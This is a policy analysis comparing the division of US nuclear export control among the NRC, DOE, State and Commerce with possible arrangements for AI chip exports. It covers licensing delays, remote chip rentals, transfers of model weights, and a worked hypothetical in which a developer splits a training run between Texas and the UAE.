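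Some of the pressure on BIS comes from its own workload rather than from other agencies. The number of applications it processed rose by 53 percent from 2013 to 2023, while the unit that handles them had 217 funded positions in fiscal 2013 and 218 in fiscal 2024. Spending more staff time on disputes would strain that unit further.

Waits apparently grew again in 2025. TTNews' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a reprinted Bloomberg report, cites data showing that licenses to send chips and related goods to allies such as Canada and Japan took an average of 76 days in the first half of that year. That is twice the 2023 average, but the 2023 figure covers all kinds of exports to all destinations. The newer data was also collected by the chip industry, which wants faster licensing.

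People familiar with BIS blamed licensing delays on staff departures, a suspension of licensing in early 2025, and the under secretary's insistence on being able to review and veto nearly every license. Another person familiar with its operations denied that closer control had caused a backlog, and said BIS had processed fewer licenses because of a 43-day government shutdown and a 15 percent fall in applications. None of these explanations involves a new reviewing agency, and companies can wait months for a license because of decisions inside the one department that issues it.

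This record suggests that a safety regulator could join reviews of AI chip exports without adding much time, though no source makes the comparison. The NRC took an average of 24 days to review Part 810 applications and did so during State's longer review, so it probably added little or nothing to the total. An AI regulator could do the same if it gave its views on the same schedule as State, Defense and Energy, had enough staff, and could see BIS's reports on buyers from the start.

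Delays could be much longer if BIS needed a regulator's concurrence, especially if the regulator first needed information or commitments from abroad. For example, if the regulator required safety test results from a foreign data center before agreeing, exporters would depend on that data center's cooperation, much as they now depend on foreign governments' promises under Part 810. Congress could reduce these delays by letting the regulator accept standard commitments from a company or country in advance, as State did with the UAE.

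## Gaps and boundary disputes between the nuclear agencies

In most of the documented cases where a nuclear export did not get proper review, an agency had neglected its own part of the work. The worst failures happened inside the Department of Energy (DOE), which went five years without a procedure for recognizing the most sensitive technology it controlled. Dividing the work also caused some problems, because two agencies could judge the same buyer by different standards, and officials who only advised on a license had less reason to keep good records of their advice.

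### Different standards for hardware and know-how

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 gave the NRC six criteria that a reactor or fuel export must meet. Congress wrote no such list for the technology and assistance that DOE authorizes under Part 810, but told the Secretary of Energy to set any necessary standards quickly. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1986) found that DOE still had no objective standards and instead weighed six factors. Four resembled the NRC's criteria, and the other two were whether the buyer could get the technology elsewhere, and American political, economic or security interests.

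| | NRC licenses for reactors and fuel | DOE authorizations in the mid-1980s |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the test | Congress | DOE |
| If the export falls short on one point | The NRC cannot issue the license, but the President can authorize the export | DOE could weigh the point against the other factors |
| Supply from other countries | Not a criterion | A factor |
| American political and economic interests | Not a criterion, though State can raise them when it reports the executive branch's judgment | A factor |
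| Who else must agree | The executive branch, through State | State |

GAO counted 47 exports that DOE approved between 1980 and the mid-1980s largely on political and economic grounds. DOE defended its flexibility as a way to influence foreign nuclear programs and perhaps get countries to accept controls they had so far refused. President Carter made a similar argument for sending fuel to India in 1980. He had to make his case to Congress, where he nearly lost, but DOE could approve exports without telling anyone outside the government how much weight it had given to politics.

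GAO also pointed out that technology can matter as much as equipment for proliferation. A country that refused international inspection of all its nuclear work could not buy an American reactor without a presidential order, but DOE could let an American company help with that country's existing reactors if the State Department agreed.

Dividing authority made unequal standards possible, but Congress created them by writing criteria for only one agency. Congress could have applied similar criteria to both agencies without merging them, and GAO suggested that Congress consider this if DOE would not act. The same mismatch could arise for AI chips if Congress wrote binding export criteria for a safety regulator but let BIS judge each sale at its own discretion.

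### Sensitive technology that DOE did not check

The 1978 Act set stricter conditions for sensitive nuclear technology, the know-how behind enrichment, reprocessing and heavy-water plants. DOE had no procedure for identifying this technology until 1983. Between 1980 and 1983, the Secretary approved eleven exports of equipment and information related to such plants abroad. They included lasers for uranium enrichment research and DOE's own help to foreign reprocessing efforts, according to GAO's *DOE's Control Over Nuclear Technology Exports* (1986). DOE did not check eight of the eleven for sensitive technology.

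Skipping the check mattered legally because the Act's extra conditions apply only when someone identifies the technology as sensitive. If any of the eight exports contained sensitive technology, it could have left the country without the promises that Congress required. GAO established that DOE had not checked, but did not show that any sensitive technology had been exported.

After 1983 DOE examined twelve more proposals for sensitive facilities. It found sensitive technology in four and did not allow its transfer. It cleared the other eight, but GAO objected to its reasoning. In 1983, for example, DOE decided that some reprocessing information was not sensitive because the recipient, Britain, could already reprocess fuel. Under the Act, sensitivity depends on how important the information is to the plant, whichever country owns the plant. DOE's view was a reasonable judgment of risk, since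 Britain had possessed nuclear weapons for thirty years, but it also freed the information from the Act's conditions, including the one on passing it to other countries.

DOE's general authorization let exporters send publicly available information abroad without asking for approval. GAO found seven reports exported on this basis that contained new analysis and were not available to the public. All seven included information about sensitive facilities.

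DOE also exported nuclear technology itself. GAO's 1987 report *Nuclear Nonproliferation* found that countries posing a proliferation or security risk routinely obtained reprocessing documents that DOE had published. In 1989 GAO noted that DOE generally needed no prior authorization to transfer nuclear technology abroad. The Freedom of Information Act required DOE to give most unclassified material to anyone who asked, including data that a private company could not have exported without a license.

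This gap came from too little division of authority, not from a boundary between agencies. DOE ran research exchanges with foreign partners and also decided which research was too sensitive to share, so it was policing itself. An outside agency with authority over DOE's transfers might have caught some of them.

DOE fixed the narrower problems. According to the follow-up notes in GAO's *Nuclear Proliferation* (1986), DOE issued new rules in December 1986 that tightened the definition of public information, clarified which activities needed permission, and required companies to report when they finished authorized work. It also began sending its own proposals for sensitive facilities to other agencies for comment, but had not added this step to the formal procedures.

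DOE refused to adopt objective standards, which GAO had already recommended in 1980, and said it would keep identifying sensitive technology case by case. Congress did nothing about either refusal.

### Control after the goods have left

The NRC has little authority over an export once it is abroad. Under section 131 of the Atomic Energy Act, DOE and the State Department decide whether the buyer may reprocess American fuel or pass it to a third country, and the NRC only advises them.

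The two stages also involve different questions. When the NRC licenses a fuel export, it asks whether the buyer has promised to seek American approval before reprocessing. When the buyer later requests that approval, the Secretaries of Energy and State must judge whether granting it would significantly increase the risk of proliferation. They must give most weight to whether the United States would have "timely warning" of a diversion, meaning enough time to react before the buying country could build a bomb.

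The NRC can insist on the firmest possible assurance that a recipient will ask for US permission before reprocessing spent fuel, but DOE can then approve the request over the NRC's advice. On paper, this handoff is one of the weakest points in the arrangement, but nobody seems to have documented a case in which it caused material to escape control. The long dispute over Tarapur's spent fuel arose because India denied that it would still need US permission after 1993, and India would presumably have said the same to a single agency.

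DOE both authorizes transfers of nuclear technology and enforces their conditions, but its record suggests that keeping both stages in one agency does not guarantee much follow-up. Of 72 authorizations for work abroad between 2008 and 2013, 70 explicitly required peaceful use, and 70 required American permission before the buyer passed the technology on. The exceptions were exports to China, which relied on similar promises in the 123 agreement. Only 13 of the 72 required measures to protect the technology.

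DOE relied mainly on exporters' required reports to check whether they were keeping these promises. In its 2014 study, GAO found that officials analyzed fewer than 10 percent of the reports in depth and had no procedure for picking out the riskiest. The officials blamed a staff shortage. Two people worked full-time on authorizations, and six others did so alongside other duties.

### Dual-use goods and the Subgroup on Nuclear Export Coordination

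Commerce licenses dual-use goods, but its licensing officers are not nuclear specialists. The 1978 Act therefore led to an interagency committee, the Subgroup on Nuclear Export Coordination, where State, Defense, Energy, Commerce, the NRC and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency could discuss difficult applications. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inspection of the Department's Export Licensing Process for Dual-Use and Munitions Commodities* (1993) describes how a case reached it:

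1. Commerce sent DOE an application if the item was on the Nuclear Referral List, a list of goods that could be significant for nuclear explosives. It also sent applications for certain other controlled goods if they were going to a nuclear facility or for a nuclear use.
2. A DOE analyst considered the item, its stated use, other sources of supply and the buyer's non-proliferation record, and could ask the national laboratories for technical advice.
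3. DOE gave Commerce a recommendation, or either department sent the case to the Subgroup because it raised doubts or needed other agencies' views.
4. The Subgroup had to make a recommendation within ninety days of Commerce's receiving the application.
5. If the agencies still disagreed, the case could go up through two more committees and the National Security Council to the President.

The Subgroup reviewed a small share of nuclear dual-use applications. Commerce referred about 6,700 a year to DOE in the early 1990s, and the Subgroup reviewed about 500 in 1992, some 400 of them at DOE's request. For some goods on the list, DOE had told Commerce that it did not need to refer applications, usually because the Subgroup had already considered similar ones.

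Four departments' inspectors general examined the system together in 1992. DOE's inspectors reviewed 60 applications from a random sample of those referred in the first half of that year and found no sign that DOE's advice on any of them was wrong. They also calculated that the two analysts who handled every case could spend at most forty minutes on each application, before allowing for vacations, training or travel.

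The inspectors couldn't tell whether the analysts had considered everything they should have, because DOE had not kept the records. One analyst said he destroyed his papers, including exporters' technical specifications and the laboratories' replies. The head of his office had decided that paper copies were unnecessary because DOE had computer records and "was not the licensing agency." But the computer records left out the reasons for DOE's advice. Since 1985 the law had required every agency that Commerce consulted to keep the facts and analysis behind its recommendation.

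DOE's role in reviewing applications for Commerce licenses provides some of the best evidence that dividing a review between agencies can itself weaken it. DOE officials treated the license as Commerce's responsibility and kept their records accordingly. DOE had no information on whether Commerce had approved or refused the applications DOE had advised on, so it could not easily learn from the results. The two departments' databases sometimes contained conflicting information about the same application.

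A regulator that only advised BIS on chip exports could develop the same habits, though this is an inference. The obvious remedies are to require written reasons, as the 1985 law did, and to have someone check that the advisers keep a record of those reasons.

The sample contained only applications that Commerce had referred. The inspectors found five that Commerce may have sent to DOE by mistake, but they could not have found any that Commerce should have sent and didn't. For identifying gaps, this limitation matters more than the missing papers.

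Applications that DOE never saw were a serious worry after the 1991 Gulf War, when international inspectors uncovered a secret Iraqi nuclear weapons program that had bought equipment from Western companies. Commerce had approved more than 700 licenses for sales to Iraq in the five years before Iraq invaded Kuwait. That total includes many goods with no nuclear use, so it does not show how many approvals the Subgroup should have stopped. The sample of 60 does not show this either, because it dates from 1992, when an embargo had already cut off nearly all trade with Iraq.

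In 1989, GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* had already found that countries posing a proliferation risk routinely obtained American dual-use goods, which have both weapons and commercial applications. Some also got around American controls by buying through countries with weak controls. Better coordination among US agencies might have reduced the direct sales, but it could have done little about the resales without help from those countries' governments.

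### What Part 810 covered, and who enforced it

The main boundary problem for technology was that companies could not tell where DOE's authority began. Part 810 defined a nuclear reactor as any apparatus, other than a bomb, designed or used to sustain a chain reaction. A reactor contains thousands of components and systems, and only some of them relate to producing bomb material. The NRC published a list of example components covered by its export rules, but DOE published nothing similar.

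Companies had particular trouble with marketing, because customers usually want to see proprietary details before agreeing to a price. DOE would not say in general which sales material needed permission, saying that it depended on the data. One company told GAO that it had waited two years for authorization to disclose the information it needed for a single marketing activity. In another case, a university officer applied for permission for a course on operating a nuclear plant. More than five weeks later, DOE asked for the foreign students' résumés, which its rules had not mentioned. Four weeks after receiving them, it told the officer that the course needed no specific authorization.

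DOE preferred companies to call with questions, and it received more than ten calls and about two letters a week. Officials did not record all the questions or answers, so nobody could check whether two companies in the same position had received the same advice. One export officer said a definition DOE gave in reply seemed to be "made up on the spot."

A company representative told GAO why some firms might choose not to ask DOE whether a transfer needs authorization. DOE could say that it does, and the firm would then have to wait. If the firm went ahead without asking and DOE later objected, the firm could argue that the regulation had not clearly forbidden the transfer. This is only one person's account of the incentives, but it is plausible, and it implies that vague rules can leave an agency with less information as well as take up its time.

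At the time, DOE relied on companies to report their own mistakes. It received at least eleven such reports between 2008 and 2013, mostly about technology shared with foreign nationals from India or China, and usually settled them in a meeting with the company. DOE had never formally punished anyone for violating Part 810, and it told GAO that it had found no willful violations. It was not well placed to know whether this was true, because it studied so few reports and gave companies no guidance on how to disclose a violation.

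DOE was also unsure whether it could impose civil fines. Its lawyers first told GAO that it could and later called the question "unsettled." In 2013, the State Department had given up control of some nuclear-related items on its arms list that the NRC or DOE also controlled. State could clearly fine violators, but the government moved items to DOE without making sure that DOE could too, which created a gap in enforcement powers. Congress removed the doubt in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2019, which expressly authorized DOE to fine violators of Part 810.

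DOE had rewritten the rule by then. *Department of Energy (DOE) Revises Regulations on Nuclear Technology Exports*, by Polonsky and Eskelsen, describes the 2015 version, the first major revision since 1986. The revised rule explicitly stated that Part 810 covers deemed exports, which DOE had regulated for decades. DOE also gave companies until August 2015 to disclose past transfers to foreign employees that they had failed to report, but did not promise to forgive them. The final text stayed close to DOE's 2013 proposal, which had kept the broad definition of a reactor, so part of the confusion probably survived.

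One change let DOE rely on the NRC's security standards. A foreign employee at an American nuclear plant no longer needed a specific authorization from DOE if those standards already allowed the employee to enter the plant unescorted. The employee had to sign a confidentiality agreement, and the employer had to notify DOE. This change would probably have helped the Indian engineer who quit before DOE's permission came through.

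### Preventing double licensing

In the 2015 rule, DOE also exempted from Part 810 any export that the NRC, State or Commerce had already approved, so that a company would not need two permissions for the same transfer. State's arms regulations contain a similar exception. According to a legal guide on Mondaq, State controls the items on the munitions list, except for some nuclear entries that the NRC or DOE may control instead.

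Exemptions like these save work by having one agency accept another's decision. They are safest where the two agencies apply similar tests. DOE looks mainly at proliferation, while Commerce also weighs commercial and foreign policy interests for a wide range of goods. DOE therefore gives up some scrutiny when it accepts a Commerce license. No source reports that a harmful transfer got through this way.

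The NRC has made a more lasting fix by transferring export control over whole categories of material to Commerce, which it can do once it decides that the materials are no longer important enough for making nuclear explosives.

In 2005, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) transferred control of most graphite exports to the Commerce Department. Very pure graphite can sustain the chain reaction in a reactor that runs on natural uranium, and such a reactor can produce plutonium for weapons. But manufacturing had improved so much that virtually all graphite counted as nuclear grade, and the NRC was licensing material for ordinary industrial products. The NRC's *Export and Import of Nuclear Equipment and Material* (2005) limited the agency's control to graphite "intended for use in a nuclear reactor," as other supplier countries already did.

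The NRC tightened its rules for the graphite it still controlled. It abolished the standing permission for small shipments, so every export for reactor use needed its own license and a review by the commissioners and the executive branch. It also dropped the minimum density, so that its rules would cover the graphite powder some advanced reactors need for their fuel. The Department of Commerce kept a minimum density for non-nuclear graphite to match the Nuclear Suppliers Group's definition. Very pure industrial graphite below that density therefore appears to fall outside Commerce's new entry, though this is unlikely to matter much.

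The NRC signed its graphite rule in October 2004 but did not publish it until July 2005, on the same day Commerce published its own. The NRC most likely waited because the two rules had to take effect together. Otherwise, both agencies or neither would have been responsible for the same shipments.

Deuterium followed in 2021. This heavy form of hydrogen is the main ingredient of heavy water, which also allows a reactor to run on natural uranium. The NRC had licensed all exports of deuterium since 1978. Manufacturers had since found uses for it in electronics, medicines and research, and a growing number needed individual licenses because they shipped more than the standing permission allowed. For most countries, the limit was 10 kilograms of deuterium or 50 kilograms of heavy water per shipment.

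The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Updates on the Export of Deuterium* (2021) moved oversight of deuterium exports for non-nuclear use to the Commerce Department. The NRC knew of no case of exported deuterium being diverted to make weapons material, and the State, Energy, Defense and Commerce Departments agreed with the change. Commerce again published a matching rule on the same day. This time the agencies allowed sixty days before the switch, and the NRC promised to contact companies with existing licenses or pending applications.

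In both transfers, the agencies adjusted a boundary without a dispute, but they did so slowly. The docket number on the deuterium rule suggests that the NRC opened the matter in 2014, seven years before it finished, and in both cases the market had changed well before the rules did.

The boundary between Commerce and the NRC can depend on what the buyer intends to do with the material. Exports of heavy water for drug research now fall under Commerce, while exports for use in a reactor fall under the NRC. The NRC accepted some risk of false declarations because Commerce would still control the exports and other authorities could detect a diversion. The Department of Energy's *HRP Training Aid Graphite* lists three Commerce categories for graphite, one NRC category and a State Department category for certain missile and rocket materials. An exporter has to know both what the graphite is and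 what it is for before it can choose the right agency.

### The suspension of licenses for China

The agencies have often acted together on China. In October 2018 the government adopted a common policy on nuclear exports there. *U.S. Policy Framework on Civil Nuclear Cooperation with China*, published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), sets out the policy for the hardware and material the NRC licenses. The executive branch would normally recommend approving exports of parts for the AP1000, a Westinghouse reactor that China had bought. It would normally recommend denying exports for Chinese designs that compete with American ones, and any exports to China General Nuclear, a state-owned company. The NRC says it evaluates these recommendations independently.

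The NRC's 2021 *Order Suspending General License Authority to Export Radioactive Material and Deuterium* suspended the general licenses for exporting these materials to China General Nuclear. The executive branch had recommended the suspension, according to the order, as quoted by Nuclear Engineering International. The NRC described the step as consistent with Commerce's Entity List, which names foreign organizations that face special export restrictions. The NRC's export page lists similar orders for some exports to Russia and Pakistan.

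In August 2023 the agencies coordinated more closely. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2023) suspended the general licenses that had let companies send certain nuclear material, and deuterium for reactors, to anyone in China, so exporters would have to apply for specific licenses. On the same day, as The National Law Review reported, Commerce extended its license requirements for China and Macau to more nuclear-related dual-use goods. If only one agency had acted, an exporter would have faced tighter rules for some of the goods in a nuclear project and the old rules for the rest.

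The Commerce Department controls exports of many of the ordinary parts of a nuclear plant, such as turbines, generators, pipes and valves. In early June 2025, Marine Link's *US Suspends Licenses to Ship Nuclear Plant Components to China* (2025), a reprinted Reuters report, said that Commerce had suspended existing licenses for parts and equipment for Chinese nuclear power plants. Four people familiar with the matter confirmed the suspensions, and two of them said they affected business worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

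The report did not mention any action by the NRC or DOE. In October 2025 the NRC's page on China still showed a presumption of approval for AP1000 equipment. The agencies may have coordinated privately, and the NRC may have been slow to update the page. But a supplier could apparently have held a valid NRC license for a reactor component while Commerce blocked the export of valves for the same plant. Since a plant needs both, Commerce could have delayed the work without the NRC's agreement.

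Commerce imposed the suspensions during a trade dispute, a few days after saying it was reviewing exports of "strategic significance" to China. Reuters could not establish whether the suspensions were connected to the dispute. If Commerce did want leverage in trade talks, it had good reason to act alone, because the NRC would have struggled to justify suspensions for that purpose under the criteria Congress gave it.

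The government lifted several other restrictions on China in early July. Mexico Business News' *US Lets GE Resume Jet Engine Exports to China's COMAC* reported that nuclear equipment was still blocked, while Okaz, a Saudi newspaper, had called its status unclear. It is uncertain whether Commerce has since restored the licenses.

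## Whether control of AI chips can be divided in the same way

Nuclear export law assigns most goods to an agency by type. Congress could not do the same for AI chips, because an AI safety regulator and BIS would both have reason to oversee the same chips. It could instead divide the decisions, so that BIS decided who may buy or rent chips abroad and the regulator decided what developers may train and release. This division would be least clear when a foreign customer rents chips inside the United States or a developer copies a model to another country.

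### The same chip at home and abroad

The use of an H200 chip, unlike that of a reactor vessel, can't be determined from the item itself, so a regulator responsible for "chips that matter for safety" would oversee nearly every chip that BIS controls.

The nuclear boundary is less clear than this contrast implies, since control of graphite and deuterium already depends on how the buyer intends to use them. Congress could also divide control of chips by location, which officials can check more easily than intended use.

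Graphite is rarely put to a different use after delivery, but a data center operator can switch a chip from recommending products to training a powerful model within minutes and without moving it. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems from its November 2026 rule, so it will have to either trust operators' statements about how they are using their chips or check that use repeatedly.

The set of relevant chips also keeps growing. In ChinaTalk's *Emergency Edition*, a January 2025 discussion of the new AI diffusion rule, Lennart Heim of RAND pointed out that chips in ordinary high-end computers could eventually cross BIS's performance limits. BIS would then have to raise the limits or license consumer goods. Nuclear regulators face less of this problem, because the amount of plutonium in a bomb changes little from year to year.

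### Counting and locating chips

International inspectors weigh nuclear material, seal containers and compare what they find with the plant's own records. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, so even small losses matter.

Chips are much more numerous, but inspectors could tolerate larger errors. BIS's threshold for a "significant" supply of computing power equals about 760 H200s, or around $23 million worth at Heim's figure of $30,000 per chip. An inspector who lost track of thirty chips would not have missed a dangerous cluster. Large clusters are also hard to hide. Jimmy Goodrich, a consultant to RAND, said in the same discussion that an AI data center can be recognized from the road by its cooling equipment.

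In practice, though, tracking is weak. The diffusion rule would have made trusted companies account for their chips twice a year and accept on-site inspections, but BIS never enforced it. The November rule's exemption for American-owned companies in Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries depends on monthly reports (Stan, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, 2026). Overseas data centers that serve companies from China, Russia, Iran or Cuba must identify their end users (ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, 2026). Neither rule requires chips to transmit their location. A Senate bill to have Commerce track AI chips had not become law as of mid-November.

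It can take a long time to establish where chips went, as in the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. By the government's account, Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. The next month, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and Commerce agents visited Megaspeed's sites with Singapore's police. In November 2026, the criminal investigation was still open, and the Treasury Secretary was complaining that Commerce had been late to restrict exports to the company.

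Chips could be easier to oversee than uranium because they can help verify their own location. A trusted server sends a chip a message and times the reply. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a reply within ten milliseconds proves that the chip is within 1,500 kilometers. A server in Abu Dhabi could therefore confirm that a chip had not gone to Shanghai. But the test does not identify who is using the chip, which matters more than location when chips are rented.

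### Renting a chip without exporting it

Patel, an analyst in the ChinaTalk discussion, said that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was a top customer of Oracle, Google and other cloud companies. Such a customer gets most of the benefit of a chip without taking delivery of one, because the data center sends it only data. Nuclear trade has no close equivalent. A foreign utility can pay an American plant to enrich uranium, but someone still has to ship the uranium, and the NRC can refuse to license the shipment.

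The Export Control Reform Act covers exports, reexports and transfers abroad but does not mention remote use. The Office of Senator McCormick (2025) argued in a press release that BIS therefore had "no authority to require a license" when a foreign company trained a model on chips under American jurisdiction. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, says more cautiously that export controls do not "clearly reach" rented computing power.

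BIS worked around the problem in November by regulating a chip's movement or change of use abroad instead of its rental. When a data center takes on large Chinese customers after the sale, BIS treats the change as a transfer within a foreign country, a category that already included a change of user or purpose. Morrison Foerster notes that this treatment applies even if the owner had no part in the original sale. The firm also calls some of BIS's statements on the legality of earlier rentals "contestable," so the approach may be challenged in court.

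Chips in the United States seem to fall outside this scheme. The rule covers data centers "wherever located", but a chip that a company buys and uses in Texas never moves abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security also describes the restrictions as applying to "overseas data centers."

The Remote Access Security Act would close most of this gap. It passed the House on 12 January 2026, and Latham & Watkins, a law firm, describes it as giving BIS authority over remote access to controlled items in the United States. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026), another firm's guide, sets out the bill's definition of remote access:

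- a foreign person uses an item under American jurisdiction;
- the person is somewhere other than where the item is;
- the connection runs through a network, such as the internet or a cloud service;
- someone knows about the access, or is negligent in not knowing.

The bill lets BIS choose which chips, countries and uses need a license. The Senate had not passed it by mid-November. IAPS warns that the Senate version defines cloud services too narrowly, so it might not cover some rentals even if the bill became law.

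The nuclear precedent is more useful than the comparison of hardware suggests, because Part 810 controls assistance to foreign nuclear programs even when no equipment leaves the country. Congress could treat large rentals of computing power as a similar form of assistance. But DOE handles a few dozen applications a year, while cloud companies take on new customers every day, so an AI agency would need to approve customers in advance or review only very large rentals.

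### Models that move as data

A developer can train a model on closely controlled chips in Texas and then send a copy anywhere. Heim made the point about theft: someone who steals a model's weights no longer needs the chips that trained it. (The thief would still need some chips to run the model, but far fewer.)

Nuclear know-how, like model weights, can be sent as data, and DOE controls it. But a country that obtains the design of an enrichment plant still has to build the plant, which takes years and requires equipment that other governments control, while a company that receives model weights can start using them the same day on computers it already owns. An agency that acts after a copy has been sent can therefore do less about model weights than about nuclear designs.

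BIS has dropped its only dedicated control on model weights, entry 4E091, but it keeps some general powers. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* explains that software and data count as "items" under BIS's regulations, and that an exporter needs a license if it knows an item will help to develop nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. This rule would cover a developer who knowingly sent a model to a weapons program, but not one who sent the same model to an ordinary customer without asking what it could do.

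There is a reasonable case for limiting controls on AI software. *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) argues that many such controls would be ineffective and that agencies have mostly declined to impose them for that reason. Published software is exempt, so a strict rule for closed models could leave equally capable open models uncontrolled.

If controls on model weights are worth having, a safety regulator seems better placed than BIS to apply them. Testing a model before its release could protect people both at home and abroad, and the most important facts about it, such as whether it can help someone make a pathogen, don't depend on where the customer is. BIS would still be needed to judge particular foreign recipients. This argument is an inference from how models spread, and the nuclear record provides no test of it.

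### Promises from other governments

Chip exports have no counterpart to 123 agreements or IAEA inspections. BIS instead imposes conditions on companies and relies on foreign police for access to sites, as it did in Singapore.

In the November rule, BIS relied on threats to influence foreign governments. It said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and that those countries might face import restrictions, tighter licensing or export bans on particular companies. Threats are quicker than negotiations, but they give American officials no right to inspect a data center, and a government that cooperates under threat has reason to do as little as it can.

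Two American agencies could still share the work despite this gap, as the NRC and the executive branch did when they licensed nuclear exports together before Congress wrote the present conditions in 1978. But the gap would limit what either agency could know. An AI regulator with a veto over chip exports would have to judge foreign data centers without anything like the IAEA's reports, and in 1982 the NRC found that even those reports had too little information to judge inspections in most countries. The United States could start with a few agreements on inspections and access to customer records with the countries that host the largest American-supplied data centers.

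### One company with chips in Texas and the Gulf

A hypothetical example shows how these problems combine. An American company owns 100,000 chips equivalent to the H200, with 60,000 in Texas and 40,000 in the United Arab Emirates. It rents 12,000 of the Texas chips and 8,000 of the Emirati chips to an AI developer in Singapore. The developer trains a model and copies it to the Emirates to serve its customers. A year later, a Chinese company buys the developer.

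The developer's 20,000 chips are enough to train a very large model. Running at 40% of their top speed, they would take about five months to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold in the diffusion rule and several Senate proposals. The Texas chips alone would need about eight months, and the Gulf chips alone about a year.

The table compares three ways of controlling the company. The first follows current law. The other two are illustrations that nobody has proposed in this form. Under the second and third, a safety regulator must approve any training run of 10^26 operations or more. Under the third, both agencies must also agree before any single foreign customer can rent more than 10,000 chips across all of the company's sites.

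| Event | BIS alone | Two agencies that only consult | Concurrence for the largest cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company ships 40,000 chips to the Gulf | BIS decides | BIS decides after asking the regulator | BIS decides, and the regulator must agree |
| Developer rents 12,000 chips in Texas | Nobody decides | Nobody decides | Both must agree |
| Developer rents 8,000 chips in the Gulf | Nobody decides | Nobody decides | Both must agree, because the total is 20,000 |
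| Developer trains the model | Nobody decides | Regulator decides, for work done in Texas | Regulator decides, for work at both sites |
| Developer copies the model to the Gulf | Nobody decides | Nobody decides | BIS decides, and the regulator must agree |
| Chinese company buys the developer | BIS decides about the Gulf chips | BIS decides about the Gulf chips after asking the regulator | Both must agree again, for both sites |

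### BIS alone

BIS makes its main decision at the start. The company needs a license for the Gulf chips because the November rule restored the license requirement for a group of countries that, as Heim noted, has included the Emirates and Saudi Arabia since 2023. If the company had built in Malaysia instead, it could probably have used the exemption for American-owned companies and filed monthly reports.

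After that, BIS has nothing to decide until the Chinese purchase, unless it attached conditions to the Gulf license. After the purchase, the developer's 8,000 Gulf chips are about ten times over the threshold, so the company needs a license to keep serving the developer there. The 12,000 chips in Texas apparently don't require one. The developer could give up the Gulf chips and rent 8,000 more in Texas, which would move a Chinese-owned customer's computing to the United States, outside BIS's control. Some officials might prefer that, since an American court can order a company in Texas to hand over its records.

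BIS can stop the export, and after the purchase it can also stop the Gulf rental. The President can overrule BIS either way. No ordinary licensing law lets anyone stop the training run on safety grounds, although a President might try to do so with emergency economic powers.

The government may never learn that the training run took place, what the finished model can do, or that the developer sent a copy to the Gulf. It might not hear about suspicious use of the Texas chips either. In June 2026 two members of the House introduced a Cloud Security Act to let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to Commerce, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), a report by the news agency IANS. The bill would still let a company that earns money from the customer decide whether to report.

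Almost all of the delay occurs inside the executive branch. The company waits for its Gulf license while BIS and the reviewing departments consider the application, and it could wait much longer if the White House is rewriting the policy. There is no review to delay the Texas site.

### A safety regulator and BIS that only consult

Under the second design, the regulator tests the developer's earlier models before approving the training run in Texas. BIS keeps its current powers over exports. Each agency must ask for the other's view but may ignore it.

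The regulator can stop a dangerous run in Texas, which nobody can do now. But the developer could then move the work to its Gulf chips and finish in about a year instead of eight months. The regulator's right to be consulted would help little, because BIS would have no decision to make even if it agreed with the regulator's warning. BIS granted the export license long ago, and until the Chinese purchase, the Gulf rental doesn't need a license.

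The developer could also avoid the regulator without breaking a rule. It could do 60% of the training in Texas, copy the unfinished model to the Gulf and do the rest there. Each stage would take about five months. The regulator would see a run of 6 × 10^25 operations, below its threshold. BIS would see a lawful data center with a Singaporean customer, and nobody would add the two stages together.

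Under this design, information that one agency holds might also never reach the other. BIS might know that a Chinese company was negotiating to buy the developer, while the regulator knew that the developer had refused to hand over test results. Each fact would make the other more worrying. DOE's officials kept poor records when they only advised Commerce on dual-use goods, and an AI regulator's staff might do the same.

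The regulator's advice to BIS might also never reach the people drafting the policy if Treasury and the National Security Council keep writing the rules, as they did in November. Their role then was unusual. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by Stan, had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

Consultation would probably add little delay to exports, as with the NRC's role in Part 810 reviews. Most of the new delay would affect training in Texas, where the developer would wait for tests. Some developers would start training in the Gulf to avoid the wait.

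### Shared records and concurrence for the largest cases

The third design joins the two agencies at the points where the second one fails. It has four parts:

1. The company files one report on its chips, sites and large customers, and both agencies can read it.
2. Both agencies must agree before a foreign customer rents more than 10,000 chips in total, before a large export of chips, and before a developer sends abroad a model trained with 10^26 operations or more.
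3. Each agency has sixty days to answer. An agency that misses the deadline must explain itself in writing and loses its veto in that case, unless it is waiting for specific information from the company or its customer.
4. The President can authorize an export, a foreign rental or a transfer of a model that one of the agencies has refused, but must publish the reasons and wait thirty days so that Congress can pass a law to stop it.

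The President cannot override domestic training decisions, just as the nuclear override covers only exports. Because *INS v. Chadha* struck down the legislative veto, the thirty-day wait is a weaker check than the one Congress had over the Tarapur fuel shipments.

In the example, the developer's request for 20,000 chips goes to both agencies before the rental starts. BIS checks who owns the developer, the regulator checks its models and safety practices, and either can refuse. The regulator counts the work in Texas and the Gulf as one training run, so dividing it no longer helps the developer. When the Chinese company buys the developer, both agencies review the rental again and can end it at both sites.

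Congress would have to pass new legislation to divide control of AI chips this way. BIS would need the power over remote access that the House voted to give it, and the regulator would need power over American companies' data centers abroad. The second power has some precedent, because BIS already requires Americans to get a license before they support certain weapons work or chip production abroad, wherever the goods come from.

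The agencies would still miss some things. A developer could rent 9,000 chips under its own name and 9,000 through a company that seems unrelated. It could use chips from a supplier that American law doesn't reach, or send a copy of its model abroad without telling anyone. Shared records would help officials notice the split rental, since a single analyst could compare the two customers' addresses, payments and staff, but they would do little about the other two problems.

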